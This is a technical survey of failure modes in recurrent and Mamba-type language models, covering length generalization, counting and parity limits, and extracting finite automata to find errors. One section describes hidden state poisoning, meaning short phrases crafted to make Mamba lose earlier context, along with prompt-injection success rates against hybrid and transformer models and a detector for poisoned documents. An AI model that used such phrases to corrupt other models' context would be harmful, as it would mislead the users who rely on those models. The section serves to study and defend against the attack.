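If unfamiliar states are the problem, training the network on them should help, and this doesn't require long texts. In state passing, nine in ten training texts start from the final state that the network reached on an unrelated text. The rest start from zeros, so that the network still works well at the start of a text. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compared this with three other choices of starting state, using 100 further training steps, about 0.02% of the original training.

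| Starting state | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers with one fixed spread | Slight improvement | No improvement | No improvement |
| Random numbers that match the mean and spread of real final states | Large improvement | Large improvement | Still fails |
| Final state of another text (state passing) | Works to 32,000 tokens | Works to 32,000 tokens | Works to 32,000 tokens |
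| Final state of the preceding part of the same text | Works to 32,000 tokens | Works to 32,000 tokens | Works to 32,000 tokens |

Realistic states worked best, and Buitrago Ruiz and Gu suspect this is because the coordinates of a large model's state depend on one another, so drawing each one independently produces combinations the model would never reach. State passing extended the usable length to 128,000 tokens with 500 training steps.

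A large state does not by itself cause poor predictions. After state passing, the model predicted well even though the norm of its state (its length as a vector) was larger than before at almost every position. Unlike before, the distribution of states stayed about the same beyond position 2,048. An alarm triggered by a large norm would therefore also go off for the repaired model.

Steady perplexity is a weak test of memory, because a model could achieve it by ignoring everything but the last 2,048 tokens. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu therefore also used tasks that depend on older material. After training with matched random states, the 780-million-parameter model retrieved a five-digit number from 256,000 tokens of filler without error. The gain was smaller on a copying task, where a model trained on sequences of 50 to 100 tokens copied 27% of the characters correctly at length 300, and 47% with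 state passing. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu did not test hybrids with attention layers.

### Decay rates and the size of the state

Lu and colleagues look for the cause in the matrix $A$, which sets how quickly Mamba forgets. Over many steps, the layer's decay factors $\exp(\Delta_t A)$ combine into

$$\exp\Big(A\sum_t \Delta_t\Big).$$

Several earlier methods for long texts adjust $\Delta_t$ or skip tokens according to its value. Changing $\Delta_t$ affects both forgetting and how much the new token adds to the state, while changing $A$ mainly affects forgetting. Lu and colleagues argue that, as the text grows, coordinates with decay factors near 1 make the state explode and those with factors near 0 make it vanish.

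Their mathematics supports only the first half of this, that slow forgetting can make the state grow. Their formula for the eventual size of the state gives a value near 0 when all the factors are near 0. But the state is then whatever the latest token contributed, which has the same typical size at any length, so fast forgetting doesn't make it vanish. The one-coordinate formula above correctly gives $\sigma^2$ for $\lambda = 0$.

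They also measured the state norm in each layer of the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2. The table shows the largest norm alongside the model's perplexity on the same collection of books.

| Text length (tokens) | Largest state norm | Perplexity, original model | Perplexity, $A$ rescaled in each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 161 | 9.5 | 4.4 |
| 4,000 | 166 | 10.5 | 3.8 |
| 8,000 | 876 | 25.5 | 3.4 |
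| 16,000 | 1,241 | 116 | 3.3 |
| 32,000 | 1,202 | 634 | 4.0 |
| 64,000 | 1,243 | 1,479 | 4.7 |

The largest norm of the hidden state jumps between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, just as the predictions begin to deteriorate. From 16,000 tokens on, it barely changes while perplexity rises nearly thirteenfold, so something else must be getting worse.

The last column shows their remedy, which multiplies $A$ by one number per layer and leaves every other parameter unchanged. They choose the numbers using 20 texts of the intended length. The method greatly improves perplexity on long texts, but it also halves perplexity at 2,000 tokens, where the original model had no length problem, so part of the gain must have another source. The results are more believable when every layer uses the same multiplier. Perplexity then rises from 11.1 at 2,000 tokens to 13.2 at 64,000, which is slightly worse than the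 original model on short texts and much better on long ones.

### A task where more input should help

These failures are hard to study with text because it is hard to know how much a model should remember. Rathjens, Schiewer and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction*, used images of handwritten characters instead. Their model received small patches from random places in an image, each with its coordinates, and then had to fill in the patches at other coordinates. Every patch comes from the same image, so a network that remembers well should do better, or at least no worse, as it receives more of them.

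A Mamba model trained on up to 1,024 patches improved up to about 2,000, but its reconstructions deteriorated sharply at about 4,000 and soon became worse than guessing the average patch every time. Models trained on other lengths also broke down at about four times their training length. Adding layers improved the images, but neither more layers nor a larger state changed the length at which the model broke down. A comparable transformer did not break down this way, probably because every coordinate it was tested on had already appeared in training.

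The training length also affected how quickly the models took in new information. Rathjens and colleagues gave two models 16,384 patches from one image and then patches from another. After 8,192 patches from the second image, the model trained on up to 1,024 patches showed only the second image, while the one trained on up to 4,096 still showed traces of the first. Models trained on longer sequences were also slightly worse on short ones. Rathjens and colleagues conclude that Mamba learns a processing speed suited to its training lengths, rather than a method that works at any length.

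### Where the explanations conflict

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu disagree with Lu and colleagues about the role of the norm. State passing succeeded with a larger norm, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a growing norm causes the failure. The success of rescaling is easier to reconcile with the unexplored states hypothesis. Faster forgetting could work by keeping the state within the range that training covered, while state passing widens that range. Lu and colleagues compared their method with three others but not with state passing, so they didn't test this explanation.

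Researchers also disagree about the effect of the state's size, meaning its number of coordinates. Chen and colleagues argued in 2024 that Mamba-2 fails because its state is too large for its training length, so the model never has to learn to forget. Rathjens and colleagues could not reproduce this effect, but their models were tiny, with 16-dimensional tokens and usually eight state dimensions, and used the original Mamba on images. Their result is evidence against a general law but only weak evidence about a billion-parameter language model.

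The disagreement that matters most in practice is over the drawbacks of training a model to handle longer sequences. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu expect a little extra training to be enough. In the image experiments, however, training for longer sequences made the model worse on short ones. Giving it the sequence length in advance improved results within the training range but weakened them beyond it. Nobody has shown whether state passing avoids this trade-off in the image task, so a developer who uses it should retest the model on short inputs as well as long ones.

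In all three studies, the lengths seen in training matter a great deal. The studies show by measurement that their remedies work up to some tested length. Showing that a state stays within a safe region forever requires a proof about its stability.

### Counting

State passing can't help a network whose state can't hold the necessary information. Counting is a simple example. The strings $a^n b^n$ consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. To recognise them at every length, a network has to remember how many a's it has read, and that number has no upper limit.

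An LSTM can count with a single memory coordinate. If the forget gate and the input gate are both at 1, and the value added is +1 for an a and −1 for a b, the memory holds the difference between the two counts. A GRU cannot count this way, because its state always stays between −1 and 1. If it can distinguish only finitely many values in that interval, then two different numbers of a's must eventually lead to the same state. From then on, the network gives the same answer for both, whatever follows, although they require different numbers of b's. An Elman network has the same limit, because its tanh also keeps its state between −1 and 1.

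Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, proved this difference and then tested what networks learn in practice by training an LSTM and a GRU, each with a ten-dimensional state, on examples with $n$ up to 100. The LSTM learned to count and was correct up to $n = 256$. Beyond that, it rejected $a^n b^n$ and accepted strings with one b too many. Its gates were not quite at their limits, so it added slightly more for each a than it subtracted for each b. A mismatch of 0.002 per pair would add up to about half a unit by $n = 256$, enough to confuse neighbouring counts.

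The same LSTM had scored 100% on 1,000 random strings with $n$ up to 200. By the formula for a test with no failures, this supports a failure rate below 0.3% on strings of that kind. That bound does not apply to $n = 300$, where the network rejects the correct string.

The GRU made mistakes even within its training range, accepting strings with one b too many from $n = 39$ onwards. The choice of training examples may have contributed. Weiss and colleagues made the incorrect examples by drawing the two counts independently, so only about one in a hundred had exactly one extra b. A GRU could learn to reject nearly all the incorrect examples without learning to count precisely.

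These results depend on what "finite precision" means. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, explain that Weiss and colleagues fixed the number of binary places after the point but let numbers be as large as necessary. If the total number of bits is fixed instead, every recurrent network, including the LSTM, has finitely many states and is a finite automaton. This difference probably explains a disagreement about Elman networks that use the function $\max(0, x)$ instead of tanh. Weiss and colleagues find that these networks can count without limit, while *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) equates the one-layer version with finite automata.

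Real hardware limits how high a counter in the hidden state can go. A counter that grows by 1 gets stuck at about 16.8 million in the usual 32-bit format and at 2,048 in the common half-precision format. The first limit rarely matters, but an ordinary document can be long enough to reach the second.

### Keeping track of a changing state

Some tasks need only a few states but require the network to update them reliably. For example, a finite automaton with two states can solve parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s. Elman networks, GRUs and LSTMs can represent any finite automaton, but Mamba can't represent the one for parity.

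Mamba fails to track whether a long string of 1s has odd or even length because it multiplies its old state only by positive factors. On such a string, a first-layer coordinate undergoes the same update $h \mapsto \lambda h + b$ at every step. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, the states are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2, while the correct answer keeps alternating between odd and even. With $\lambda = 1$, the state grows steadily, but the layer normalises its output, which still converges. Sarrof and colleagues proved that the output converges for any number of layers. At fixed precision, the network's outputs for odd and even strings are therefore identical beyond some length.

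The network could compute parity by starting from $h_0 = 1$ and multiplying the state by −1 for each 1 and by +1 for each 0. The sign of the state would then give the parity. (Sarrof and colleagues print the factor for a 0 as 0, presumably a misprint, since that would erase the state.) This method requires factors that depend on the input and can be negative, and Mamba's depend on the input but are never negative.

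Sarrof and colleagues also showed that such layers can imitate exactly those finite automata that never need to count in cycles, as parity does in cycles of two. Many useful tasks don't require such counting. One is matching the email pattern, so a Mamba-type model could in principle check addresses of any length. Another is remembering the last value that an instruction wrote, a task on which transformers often fail at unfamiliar lengths. The table summarises what each design can represent under the convention that allows numbers of any size.

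| Network | Last written value | Parity | $a^n b^n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elman (with tanh) and GRU | Yes | Yes | No |
| LSTM | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mamba | Yes | No | Yes |

*A Survey of Neural Networks and Formal Languages* (2020) ranks the classic networks in the same order. Mamba doesn't fit this ranking, because it can count without limit but can't determine whether the count is even.

The order of the 1s doesn't affect parity, but order does matter when a program swaps the contents of variables. If x, y and z hold 0, 1 and 2, swapping x with y and then y with z leaves 1, 2, 0, while the same two swaps in the opposite order leave 2, 0, 1. Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, studied layers like Mamba's whose factors may also be negative or complex. They proved that a single such layer cannot track the swaps, because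 it multiplies each coordinate by a series of numbers and the order of multiplication makes no difference. The layer also adds something at each step, and the effect of these additions does depend on order, but they show that this doesn't help at finite precision.

Two layers are enough for three variables. One can track whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and the other can use that result to track how far the three values have rotated. In general, such a model needs one layer for each order-independent step into which the task can be divided. Rearrangements of five objects cannot be divided in this way, so no number of these layers can track them over sequences of every length.

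Shakerinava and colleagues found that multi-layer models often failed to learn to track states when order mattered, even on tasks that the theory allows two layers to solve. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) reports better results with a design whose transition matrix depends on the input and can mix the coordinates of the state. A single layer of this design learned to combine permutations, as a classic recurrent network can. It was an open question whether such a layer would be practical in a large language model. Mamba-3's complex factors and M²RNN's non-linear update are more recent attempts to add this kind of state tracking.

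What a developer can do about an error depends on whether the network's design can't represent the task or the network only failed to learn it. If the design can't represent the task, more data may push the first failure to a greater length but won't eliminate failures. If it can, as with the LSTM that lost count at 256, an exact solution exists and better training might find it. Test results alone can't distinguish these cases, because either network can be perfect over the tested lengths. These proofs cover recurrent layers without attention, so hybrids need a separate analysis.

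### Text that overwrites the state

The state can also lose information it has already stored correctly. A Mamba layer uses the current token to compute how much of its state to forget, so whoever writes the text has some control over what is lost. Le Mercier and colleagues call the deliberate use of this control hidden state poisoning. They look for short phrases that make a model lose information about earlier text.

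Their argument uses a simple bound. Suppose that every token in the phrase shrinks the old state to at most a fraction $\rho$ of its size, where $\rho < 1$. After $L$ tokens, at most $\rho^L \lVert h\rVert$ of the old state remains. If the last token adds a contribution of size $m$, that contribution is larger than the remainder once

$$L > \frac{\ln(\lVert h\rVert/m)}{-\ln\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ and a state 100 times the size of the new contribution, seven tokens are enough. Faster forgetting lowers this number. For example, if a developer doubled $A$ to keep the state in range on long texts, $\rho$ would become $\rho^2$, and the required length would halve for the same $m$. The bound shows that overwriting is possible in a layer, but not that a phrase of real words will cause it or that the whole model will then answer wrongly.

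Le Mercier and colleagues tested this with a benchmark called RoBench-25, built from the abstracts of 120 research papers, with two true-or-false questions about each. Each prompt contains one abstract, then the poisoning phrase, then up to six unrelated abstracts, and finally the questions. Scores run from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect answers, so an accuracy of 75% gives a score of 0.5. The researchers tried seven poisoning phrases written by hand.

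| Model | Type | Score without a phrase | Scores with the seven phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 2.8 billion parameters | Recurrent | 0.242 | 0.017 to 0.200 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | Transformer | 0.033 | 0.004 to 0.138 |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | Transformer | 1.000 | 0.983 to 1.000 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini, 52 billion | Hybrid | 1.000 | 0.992 to 1.000 |

Mamba's accuracy fell from about 62% to about 55%. Its average score fell by 62%, a large percentage because Mamba was barely better than guessing to begin with. Across all prompt variants, five of the seven phrases each caused a statistically significant loss of 5 to 8 percentage points, and the other two caused no statistically significant loss.

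The loss doesn't seem to come mainly from Mamba following an instruction to forget. In a separate search, a phrase that described the earlier material as deleted caused a loss of 7.5 points, but a version that described it as safely kept still caused a loss of 5.4. Some of the information also probably survived. When a later sentence mentioned the abstract's title, Mamba's average score with the seven phrases rose from 0.09 to 0.17, even though the title alone doesn't answer the questions.

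The comparison with transformers is imperfect. Pythia has the same size and training data as Mamba, but its accuracy was close to chance even without a phrase, so it could not fall much further. SmolLM3 started with much higher accuracy and lost almost none of it, but its developers had trained it to follow instructions, unlike Mamba's. Le Mercier and colleagues know of no instruction-trained Mamba of similar size that would show whether the architecture or the training explains the difference.

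Jamba resisted all seven phrases, presumably because its attention layers can look up the original abstract. Its score did fall to 0 on one input found by an optimisation program, but so did the score of Pythia, a pure transformer, and the input contained a special control token that can disrupt attention. Le Mercier and colleagues accept that this input probably doesn't isolate a weakness of recurrence, although their paper's abstract cites Jamba's collapse as a contrast with pure transformers. Another hybrid, Nemotron-3-Nano, scored 0.892 without a phrase, 0.683 with one of the seven, and at least 0.892 with each of the other six.

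The better evidence about Jamba comes from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a text that the model is supposed to process. A plain hidden instruction had a success value of 0.49 against Jamba, and adding a combination of poisoning-like phrases raised it to 0.74. The same combination raised the value from 0.40 to 0.51 for a Llama transformer with 8 billion parameters and lowered it from 0.27 to 0.17 for one with 70 billion. But one component of the combination, used alone, multiplied the success value by 1.46 for both Jamba and the larger Llama, and a vulnerability specific to recurrence should not have produced equal increases.

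The study also shows that a scoring error can look like a network failure. With one phrase, an earlier version of the scoring program cut the first letter off every answer and marked all 960 of Mamba's answers wrong. Mamba's true accuracy was 59.7%, slightly below its accuracy without a phrase. An automated search for more damaging phrases then exploited the same error, and 38 of the 146 phrases it tried on Mamba had to be discarded.

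One of the main findings about Mamba's inner workings appears to depend on the uncorrected score. Le Mercier and colleagues report a correlation of −0.97 between benchmark scores and the size of one middle layer's output, across the seven phrases and the clean prompt. For prompts with the reminder, their published layer outputs and corrected scores give a correlation of only about −0.1. Replacing the affected phrase's corrected score with 0 brings the correlation back to −0.97. The middle layers may still matter, since phrases optimised to enlarge that layer's output did lower Mamba's score. Le Mercier and colleagues also built a detector that uses the outputs of Mamba's layers to find poisoned documents, and they report an F1 score (which counts both missed attacks and false alarms) of 99.3%. They evaluated it on résumé screening, and its accuracy on other kinds of text is unknown.

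## Finding errors by extracting a finite automaton from the network

A developer who suspects that a network has learned the wrong rule can try to write down the rule it did learn. If the network accepts or rejects strings, a convenient form is a finite automaton, which has a list of states, some of them accepting, and a table that gives the next state for each state and letter. To compare two automata, a program runs them side by side and looks for a reachable pair of states in which one accepts and the other rejects. An automaton with 13 states can recognise the email addresses from the first section, so comparing it with an automaton of 100 states means checking at most 1,300 pairs, and the result holds for strings of every length. The network itself has far too many states to check this way. Findings about the automaton apply to the network only if the two match, which is hard to test.

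### Learning an automaton from queries

Most of the methods in this section use L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an unknown language (a set of strings) from answers to two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton recognises exactly that language. If it doesn't, the answer includes a counterexample, a string that the automaton wrongly accepts or rejects.

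For example, suppose L* is learning the language of all strings of 0s and 1s that contain 11. It starts with membership queries for the empty string, 0 and 1. None of them is in the language, so L* proposes an automaton with a single state that rejects everything. The equivalence query returns a counterexample, such as 11. L* takes the ending 1 from this counterexample, appends it to every string in its table and queries the results. The string 1 now differs from the empty string, because adding a 1 to it gives 11, which is in the language. It therefore needs its own state, and its extension 11 needs a third state.

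| String | On its own | Followed by 1 | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | reject | reject | A |
| 0 | reject | reject | A |
| 1 | reject | accept | B |
| 10 | reject | reject | A |
| 11 | accept | accept | C |
| 110 | accept | accept | C |
| 111 | accept | accept | C |

Strings with the same answers share a state, and the one-letter extensions determine the transitions. For example, 10 has the same answers as the empty string, so a 0 takes the automaton from B back to A. The second equivalence query confirms this automaton. L* has used two equivalence queries and membership queries for 11 different strings.

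If some finite automaton recognises the language and all the answers are right, L* finds the smallest such automaton. It takes a number of steps polynomial in that automaton's number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. Each automaton L* proposes is also minimal, so for any two of its states, the automaton accepts some ending from one and rejects it from the other.

### Using the network to answer the queries

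A membership query can be answered by running the trained network on the string and checking whether it accepts. Equivalence queries are much harder. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in the worst case, a sound verifier that sees only a model's answers needs a number of queries proportional to the number of possible inputs. This is because the model might differ from the automaton on a single string, and the verifier couldn't detect the difference from the model's answers on other strings.

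Weiss and colleagues therefore use the hidden state as well. They divide the space of hidden states into regions and treat each region as one state of a second automaton, the abstraction. To find where a letter leads from a region, they run the network on that letter from the first hidden state that reached the region. Their program explores the abstraction and the L* automaton in parallel, shortest strings first, and stops when it finds one of two conflicts.

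In the simpler kind of conflict, the network accepts a string that the L* automaton rejects, or the reverse. The program returns this string to L* as a counterexample.

In the other conflict, two strings $u$ and $v$ reach the same region but different states of the L* automaton. Because that automaton is minimal, there is an ending $s$ for which it accepts one of $us$ and $vs$ and rejects the other. The program runs the network on both. If the network disagrees with the automaton on either string, that string is a counterexample. If the network agrees on both, the region is too coarse, because it contains hidden states that lead to different results after the same ending. The program then splits the region and starts exploring again. If the program finishes exploring without a conflict, it accepts the automaton.

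To split a region, Weiss and colleagues train a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to separate the new hidden state from the others. This adds only one region at a time, even if the hidden state has hundreds of coordinates. Because the search begins with a single region and could stop too early, they instead make the first split along the ten coordinates that differ most, which creates up to 1,024 regions. They also supply one accepted and one rejected string at the start.

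The network and the automaton do disagree on every counterexample, since the program has run the network on it. But someone has to check the string against the specification to tell whether the network is wrong.

The one-number network from the first section illustrates the procedure and a way it can fail. If the network's acceptance threshold is lowered from 0.5 to 0.4, L* first proposes the two-state automaton for strings that end in 1. The empty string leaves the hidden state at 0, and the string 1 moves it to 0.76. Both values are in the only region, but the two strings lead to different states of the automaton. The network and the automaton both reject the empty string and accept 1, so the program splits the region halfway between the two values, at 0.38. On the second pass, 10 gives a hidden state of 0.36, in the lower region, and 11 gives 0.88, in the upper one. Both results match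 the automaton and no new region has appeared, so the program wrongly accepts the automaton.

However, the string 110 gives a state of 0.414, which is above the threshold, so the network accepts a string that ends in 0. It also accepts every other string that ends in 110, and these strings make up an eighth of all strings of any given length from three upwards. The program missed them because it computed transitions out of the upper region only from 0.76 and never from 0.88. Testing twenty random strings would have had a 93% chance of exposing the error.

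### Errors in networks with perfect test scores

Weiss and colleagues first tested their program on the Tomita grammars, seven small languages of 0s and 1s that researchers have long used for such tests. One contains all strings without 000, and another all strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. The languages need automata with at most five states. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU on each language, and the program recovered the correct automaton every time in under two seconds.

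Earlier methods fixed the partition in advance. In 1996, Omlin and Giles divided each coordinate of the hidden state into equal intervals, which worked for networks with eight coordinates. With 50 coordinates, dividing each one into just two intervals gives $2^{50}$ regions. When Weiss and colleagues applied this method to GRUs trained on random ten-state languages, it had not finished after 1,000 seconds and had often produced more than 60,000 states. Their own method produced automata of 10 or 11 states for all but one of these networks within 30 seconds.

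They then studied languages where a network can score perfectly and still be wrong. The four networks below were all correct on every training string, and the last three were also correct on a test set of 2,000 strings.

| Task | Network | Training strings | A string the network wrongly accepts | Time to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced parentheses among letters | GRU | 44,697 | An unbalanced string | 10.7 s |
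| Email addresses | LSTM | 40,000 | 25.net | 1.6 s |
| The digits 1 to 5 in order, among letters | LSTM | 20,000 | aca11 | 85.4 s |
| Simple lists in the JSON data format | GRU | 20,000 | A list that opens twice and has no items | 7.1 s |

The digit task shows why the second automaton is useful. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed exactly the automaton for the intended language. A developer who knew the specification might have stopped there, but the program kept searching and found that the network wrongly accepts aca11, which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5.

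No finite automaton can recognize balanced parentheses at every nesting depth, because it would have to count without limit. L* produced a series of automata, each correct up to some depth, and nearly every counterexample raised that depth by one. The automata extracted from the GRU reached depth eight before the program found an unbalanced string that the network accepts.

Weiss and colleagues also tried answering the equivalence queries with random strings, up to 1,000 of each length. In 400 seconds this reached only depth two for the GRU and three for an LSTM, and found no error. Most of the useful counterexamples consisted only of parentheses. The alphabet has 26 letters and two parentheses, so a random string of ten characters contains only parentheses with probability $(2/28)^{10}$, or about $3.5 \times 10^{-12}$.

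For the email network, random sampling found no counterexample beyond the one it started with, while the partition method generated seven. The network misclassified three of them (25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net), none of which has an @. It correctly rejected the other four, which the automaton accepted.

Half of the test set consisted of invalid strings, made by adding, removing, changing or moving up to nine characters of valid addresses, and the network rejected them all. But the valid addresses had at least two characters on each side of the @, followed by an ending of at least four, so none was shorter than nine characters. The three misclassified strings are six or seven characters long. Short strings were probably rare among the invalid examples too, which may be why neither training nor testing exposed the problem.

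### Random equivalence queries with a guarantee

The partition finds errors that random strings miss, but its final acceptance comes with no measure of confidence. Angluin also described a variant of L* that provides one. It replaces each equivalence query with a test on random strings, and accepts the automaton if it agrees with the network on all of them. Mayr and Yovine adapted this variant to neural networks in 2018. As Khmelnitsky and colleagues describe it, the number of random strings after $n$ earlier equivalence queries is

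$$r_n = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\gamma} + (n+1)\ln 2\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the maximum tolerated share of strings on which the automaton and the network disagree, and $\gamma$ is the maximum tolerated risk of accepting an automaton whose share of disagreements exceeds $\varepsilon$.

The sample has to grow because every equivalence query is another chance for a bad automaton to pass by luck. If an automaton disagrees with the network on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of strings, it passes the test with probability at most

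$$(1-\varepsilon)^{r_n} \le e^{-\varepsilon r_n} = \frac{\gamma}{2^{n+1}}.$$

Over the whole run, these risks add up to at most $\gamma/2 + \gamma/4 + \gamma/8 + \dots = \gamma$. With both parameters at 0.0005, the first test uses about 16,600 strings, and each later test uses about 1,400 more than the one before.

An automaton that passes the tests is "probably approximately correct", which means that, with confidence $1-\gamma$, it disagrees with the network on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of strings from the test distribution. If a program proves that the automaton satisfies a specification, the network violates it on at most the same fraction of strings. Like the earlier bounds on failure rates, this bound may not hold for other distributions.

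The parentheses example shows how weak this guarantee can be. Suppose the network is correct on strings of ten characters, and an automaton is correct up to nesting depth two but rejects anything deeper. On random strings of that length, the two disagree about once in three million. The automaton would almost certainly pass a test with $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, and the formal guarantee would hold, even though the automaton can't handle deeper nesting, which is what makes the language difficult.

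L* may also never finish, because a finite automaton may not be able to recognise the network's language. Mayr and Yovine therefore limit the number of states and the length of the strings in membership queries. If a run stops at one of these limits, its last automaton hasn't passed a test, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Checking the specification during extraction

Both methods try to copy the network's whole behaviour. A developer with a specification may not need a full copy, since a rough automaton can be enough to find a violation. Khmelnitsky and colleagues call their version of this approach property-directed verification. Their specification is an automaton $A$ that accepts every string the network is allowed to accept, and possibly more. For XML documents, which mark up text with pairs of tags, $A$ might require only that some closing tag follows each opening tag, without checking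 that there are equally many of each.

Each time L* proposes an automaton $H$, the program checks exactly whether $H$ accepts any string that $A$ rejects. If so, it runs the network on that string. If the network also accepts the string, the program has found an error and stops. If the network rejects it, L* uses the string as a counterexample to improve $H$. Once $H$ accepts no string that $A$ rejects, the program draws random strings and looks for one that the network accepts and $H$ rejects. If it finds one, it returns that string to L* as a counterexample. If it finds none, it reports that the property holds.

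This report gives the same statistical guarantee as one from plain random testing. $A$ accepts everything that $H$ accepts, so the network differs from $H$ on every string where it violates $A$. If the random test shows that such differences are rarer than $\varepsilon$, then so are violations. Comparing $H$ with $A$ exactly therefore helps to find errors but doesn't make the final verdict a proof.

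Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested three methods on 30 LSTMs and 138 specifications. They had trained the LSTMs on random automata with up to 30 states. Each run had a time limit of ten minutes.

| Method | Specifications with a violation found | Average time | Average length of the violating string | Average membership queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings only | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
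| Extract an automaton first, then check it | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed verification | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

The property-directed method was the fastest and made a tenth as many queries as random testing. Its final automata had 26 states on average, compared with 319 for the method that extracts the automaton first. But random testing found violations of at least 13 specifications where the property-directed method found none. This may be because random testing could draw up to 16.6 million strings, about a thousand times as many as the first random test in the property-directed method.

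Errors were also easier to find in these networks than in the email LSTM. Khmelnitsky and colleagues kept any network with more than 95% accuracy on its training set, so many of them probably made plenty of errors that could be found by testing random strings.

On the seven networks for contact sequences described earlier, random testing took about as long as the property-directed method but returned longer violations. Their average length was 13, and one was a chain of 71 people at a conference. The property-directed method always returned a pair of people who, according to the data, had never met. From a pair, a developer can see immediately which connection the network got wrong, while in a chain of 71 the fault could be anywhere.

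The automaton can also help find a family of errors from a single one. Suppose that an error consists of a beginning $w_1$ and an end $w_2$, and that reading a string $\ell$ after $w_1$ returns both $H$ and $A$ to the states they were in after $w_1$. Then $H$ accepts and $A$ rejects every string of the form $w_1\ell^n w_2$, where $\ell$ is repeated $n$ times. The network might still behave differently from $H$, so Khmelnitsky and colleagues also ran the network on these strings, and this is how they found the families of errors described earlier.

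### How far to trust the automaton

An extracted automaton can differ from the intended language because the network learned the wrong language or because the extraction copied the network badly, as *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) points out. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measure the two separately, using the automaton's accuracy, which is the share of test strings it classifies correctly, and its fidelity, which is the share on which it agrees with the network.

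An extracted automaton with high accuracy but imperfect fidelity can hide the network's errors, and this appears to have happened with one of the Tomita networks. The sixth grammar contains the strings in which the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of three. Its network scored 99.94% on the development set, so it misclassified a few strings. Yet the extraction returned the correct automaton for the grammar, which classifies those strings correctly. The automaton must therefore disagree with the network on them, but the partition method accepted it anyway, hiding the errors that a developer would want to know about.

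Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the automaton and the abstraction does not prove that either matches the network. In another 54 experiments with random languages, 36 extractions produced exactly the target automaton. One stopped far too early, with two states for a language that needs five. Weiss and colleagues suggest a finer first split when sampling shows that the automaton is too simple. Someone therefore still has to compare the automaton with the network on new strings before using it.

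Extraction can also run out of time. If the network treats a few odd strings differently from similar ones, L* adds states to account for them. On the email network, it reached 134 states after 178 seconds and timed out on the next refinement. The 134-state automaton classified the training strings hardly better than guessing.

Even so, that automaton shows that the network's behaviour requires at least 134 states, because L* separates two states only when the network's outputs after them differ. The email pattern requires at most 13, so the fourteenth state already proved that the network had not learned the pattern, whether or not the program had found a misclassified address by then. A large automaton can still be an accurate copy of the network. For the JSON lists, the program stopped at 441 states, and this automaton agreed with the network on every string that Weiss and colleagues tried.

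Large alphabets make L* slow, because it has to try every letter from every state. For 134 states and 38 characters, it has to try 5,092 extensions, each combined with every ending in the table. With a language model's vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the same number of states would require 6.7 million extensions. Developers of such models would have to restrict the queries to a small set of tokens, and would learn nothing about the rest.

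Sensor readings are harder still to handle, because they can take infinitely many values. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, label the automaton's transitions with intervals of numbers instead of letters. They record an Elman network's hidden states on a set of sequences, build a tree of everything observed, and merge states whose hidden vectors point in similar directions. They adapted the Tomita grammars to sequences of numbers between −10 and 10, and within seconds extracted automata that agreed with the networks on all their tests. These languages depend only on whether each number is negative, so two intervals are enough. Slimi and colleagues warn that in general the automaton may accept sequences that the network rejects, and that with too few recorded sequences it may also reject sequences that the network accepts.

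*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) merges sequences that produce the same hidden vector. This is safe because the same later inputs will always produce the same outputs from that vector. Most methods merge vectors that are merely close, which assumes that the small difference will never change a later output.

### Extraction from state space models

Methods that use only a model's answers can be applied to any classifier of strings, including Mamba and hybrids with attention. The partition method needs all of the network's memory to fit in a hidden state of fixed size, which is true of a pure Mamba model but not of a hybrid. No published work seems to have used L* to extract automata from Mamba, although *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* has applied the approach to transformers.

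Some state space models can copy a finite automaton exactly. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) gives the construction. Each state $q$ of the automaton becomes a vector $e_q$, for example one with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and each letter $\sigma$ becomes a matrix

$$A(\sigma)=\sum_{q} e_{\delta(q,\sigma)}\,e_q^{\top},$$

where $\delta(q,\sigma)$ is the state that follows $q$ on that letter. Multiplying $e_q$ by this matrix gives the vector of the next state. For parity, the matrix for a 1 swaps two coordinates, which Mamba's diagonal matrices cannot do.

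Training may lead to a much less orderly representation. In *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning*, Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026) trained simple linear state space models to imitate small controllers from SYNTCOMP, a competition for programs that build controllers from specifications. The models imitated 33.3% of the controllers perfectly, while L*, which queried the controllers directly, imitated 77.3% perfectly. For one controller that a model imitated perfectly on the test data, they compared the model's hidden states with the controller's true states. Hidden states for different true states overlapped considerably, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.41, where 1 means that the hidden states fall into exactly the right groups and 0 is the score expected by chance.

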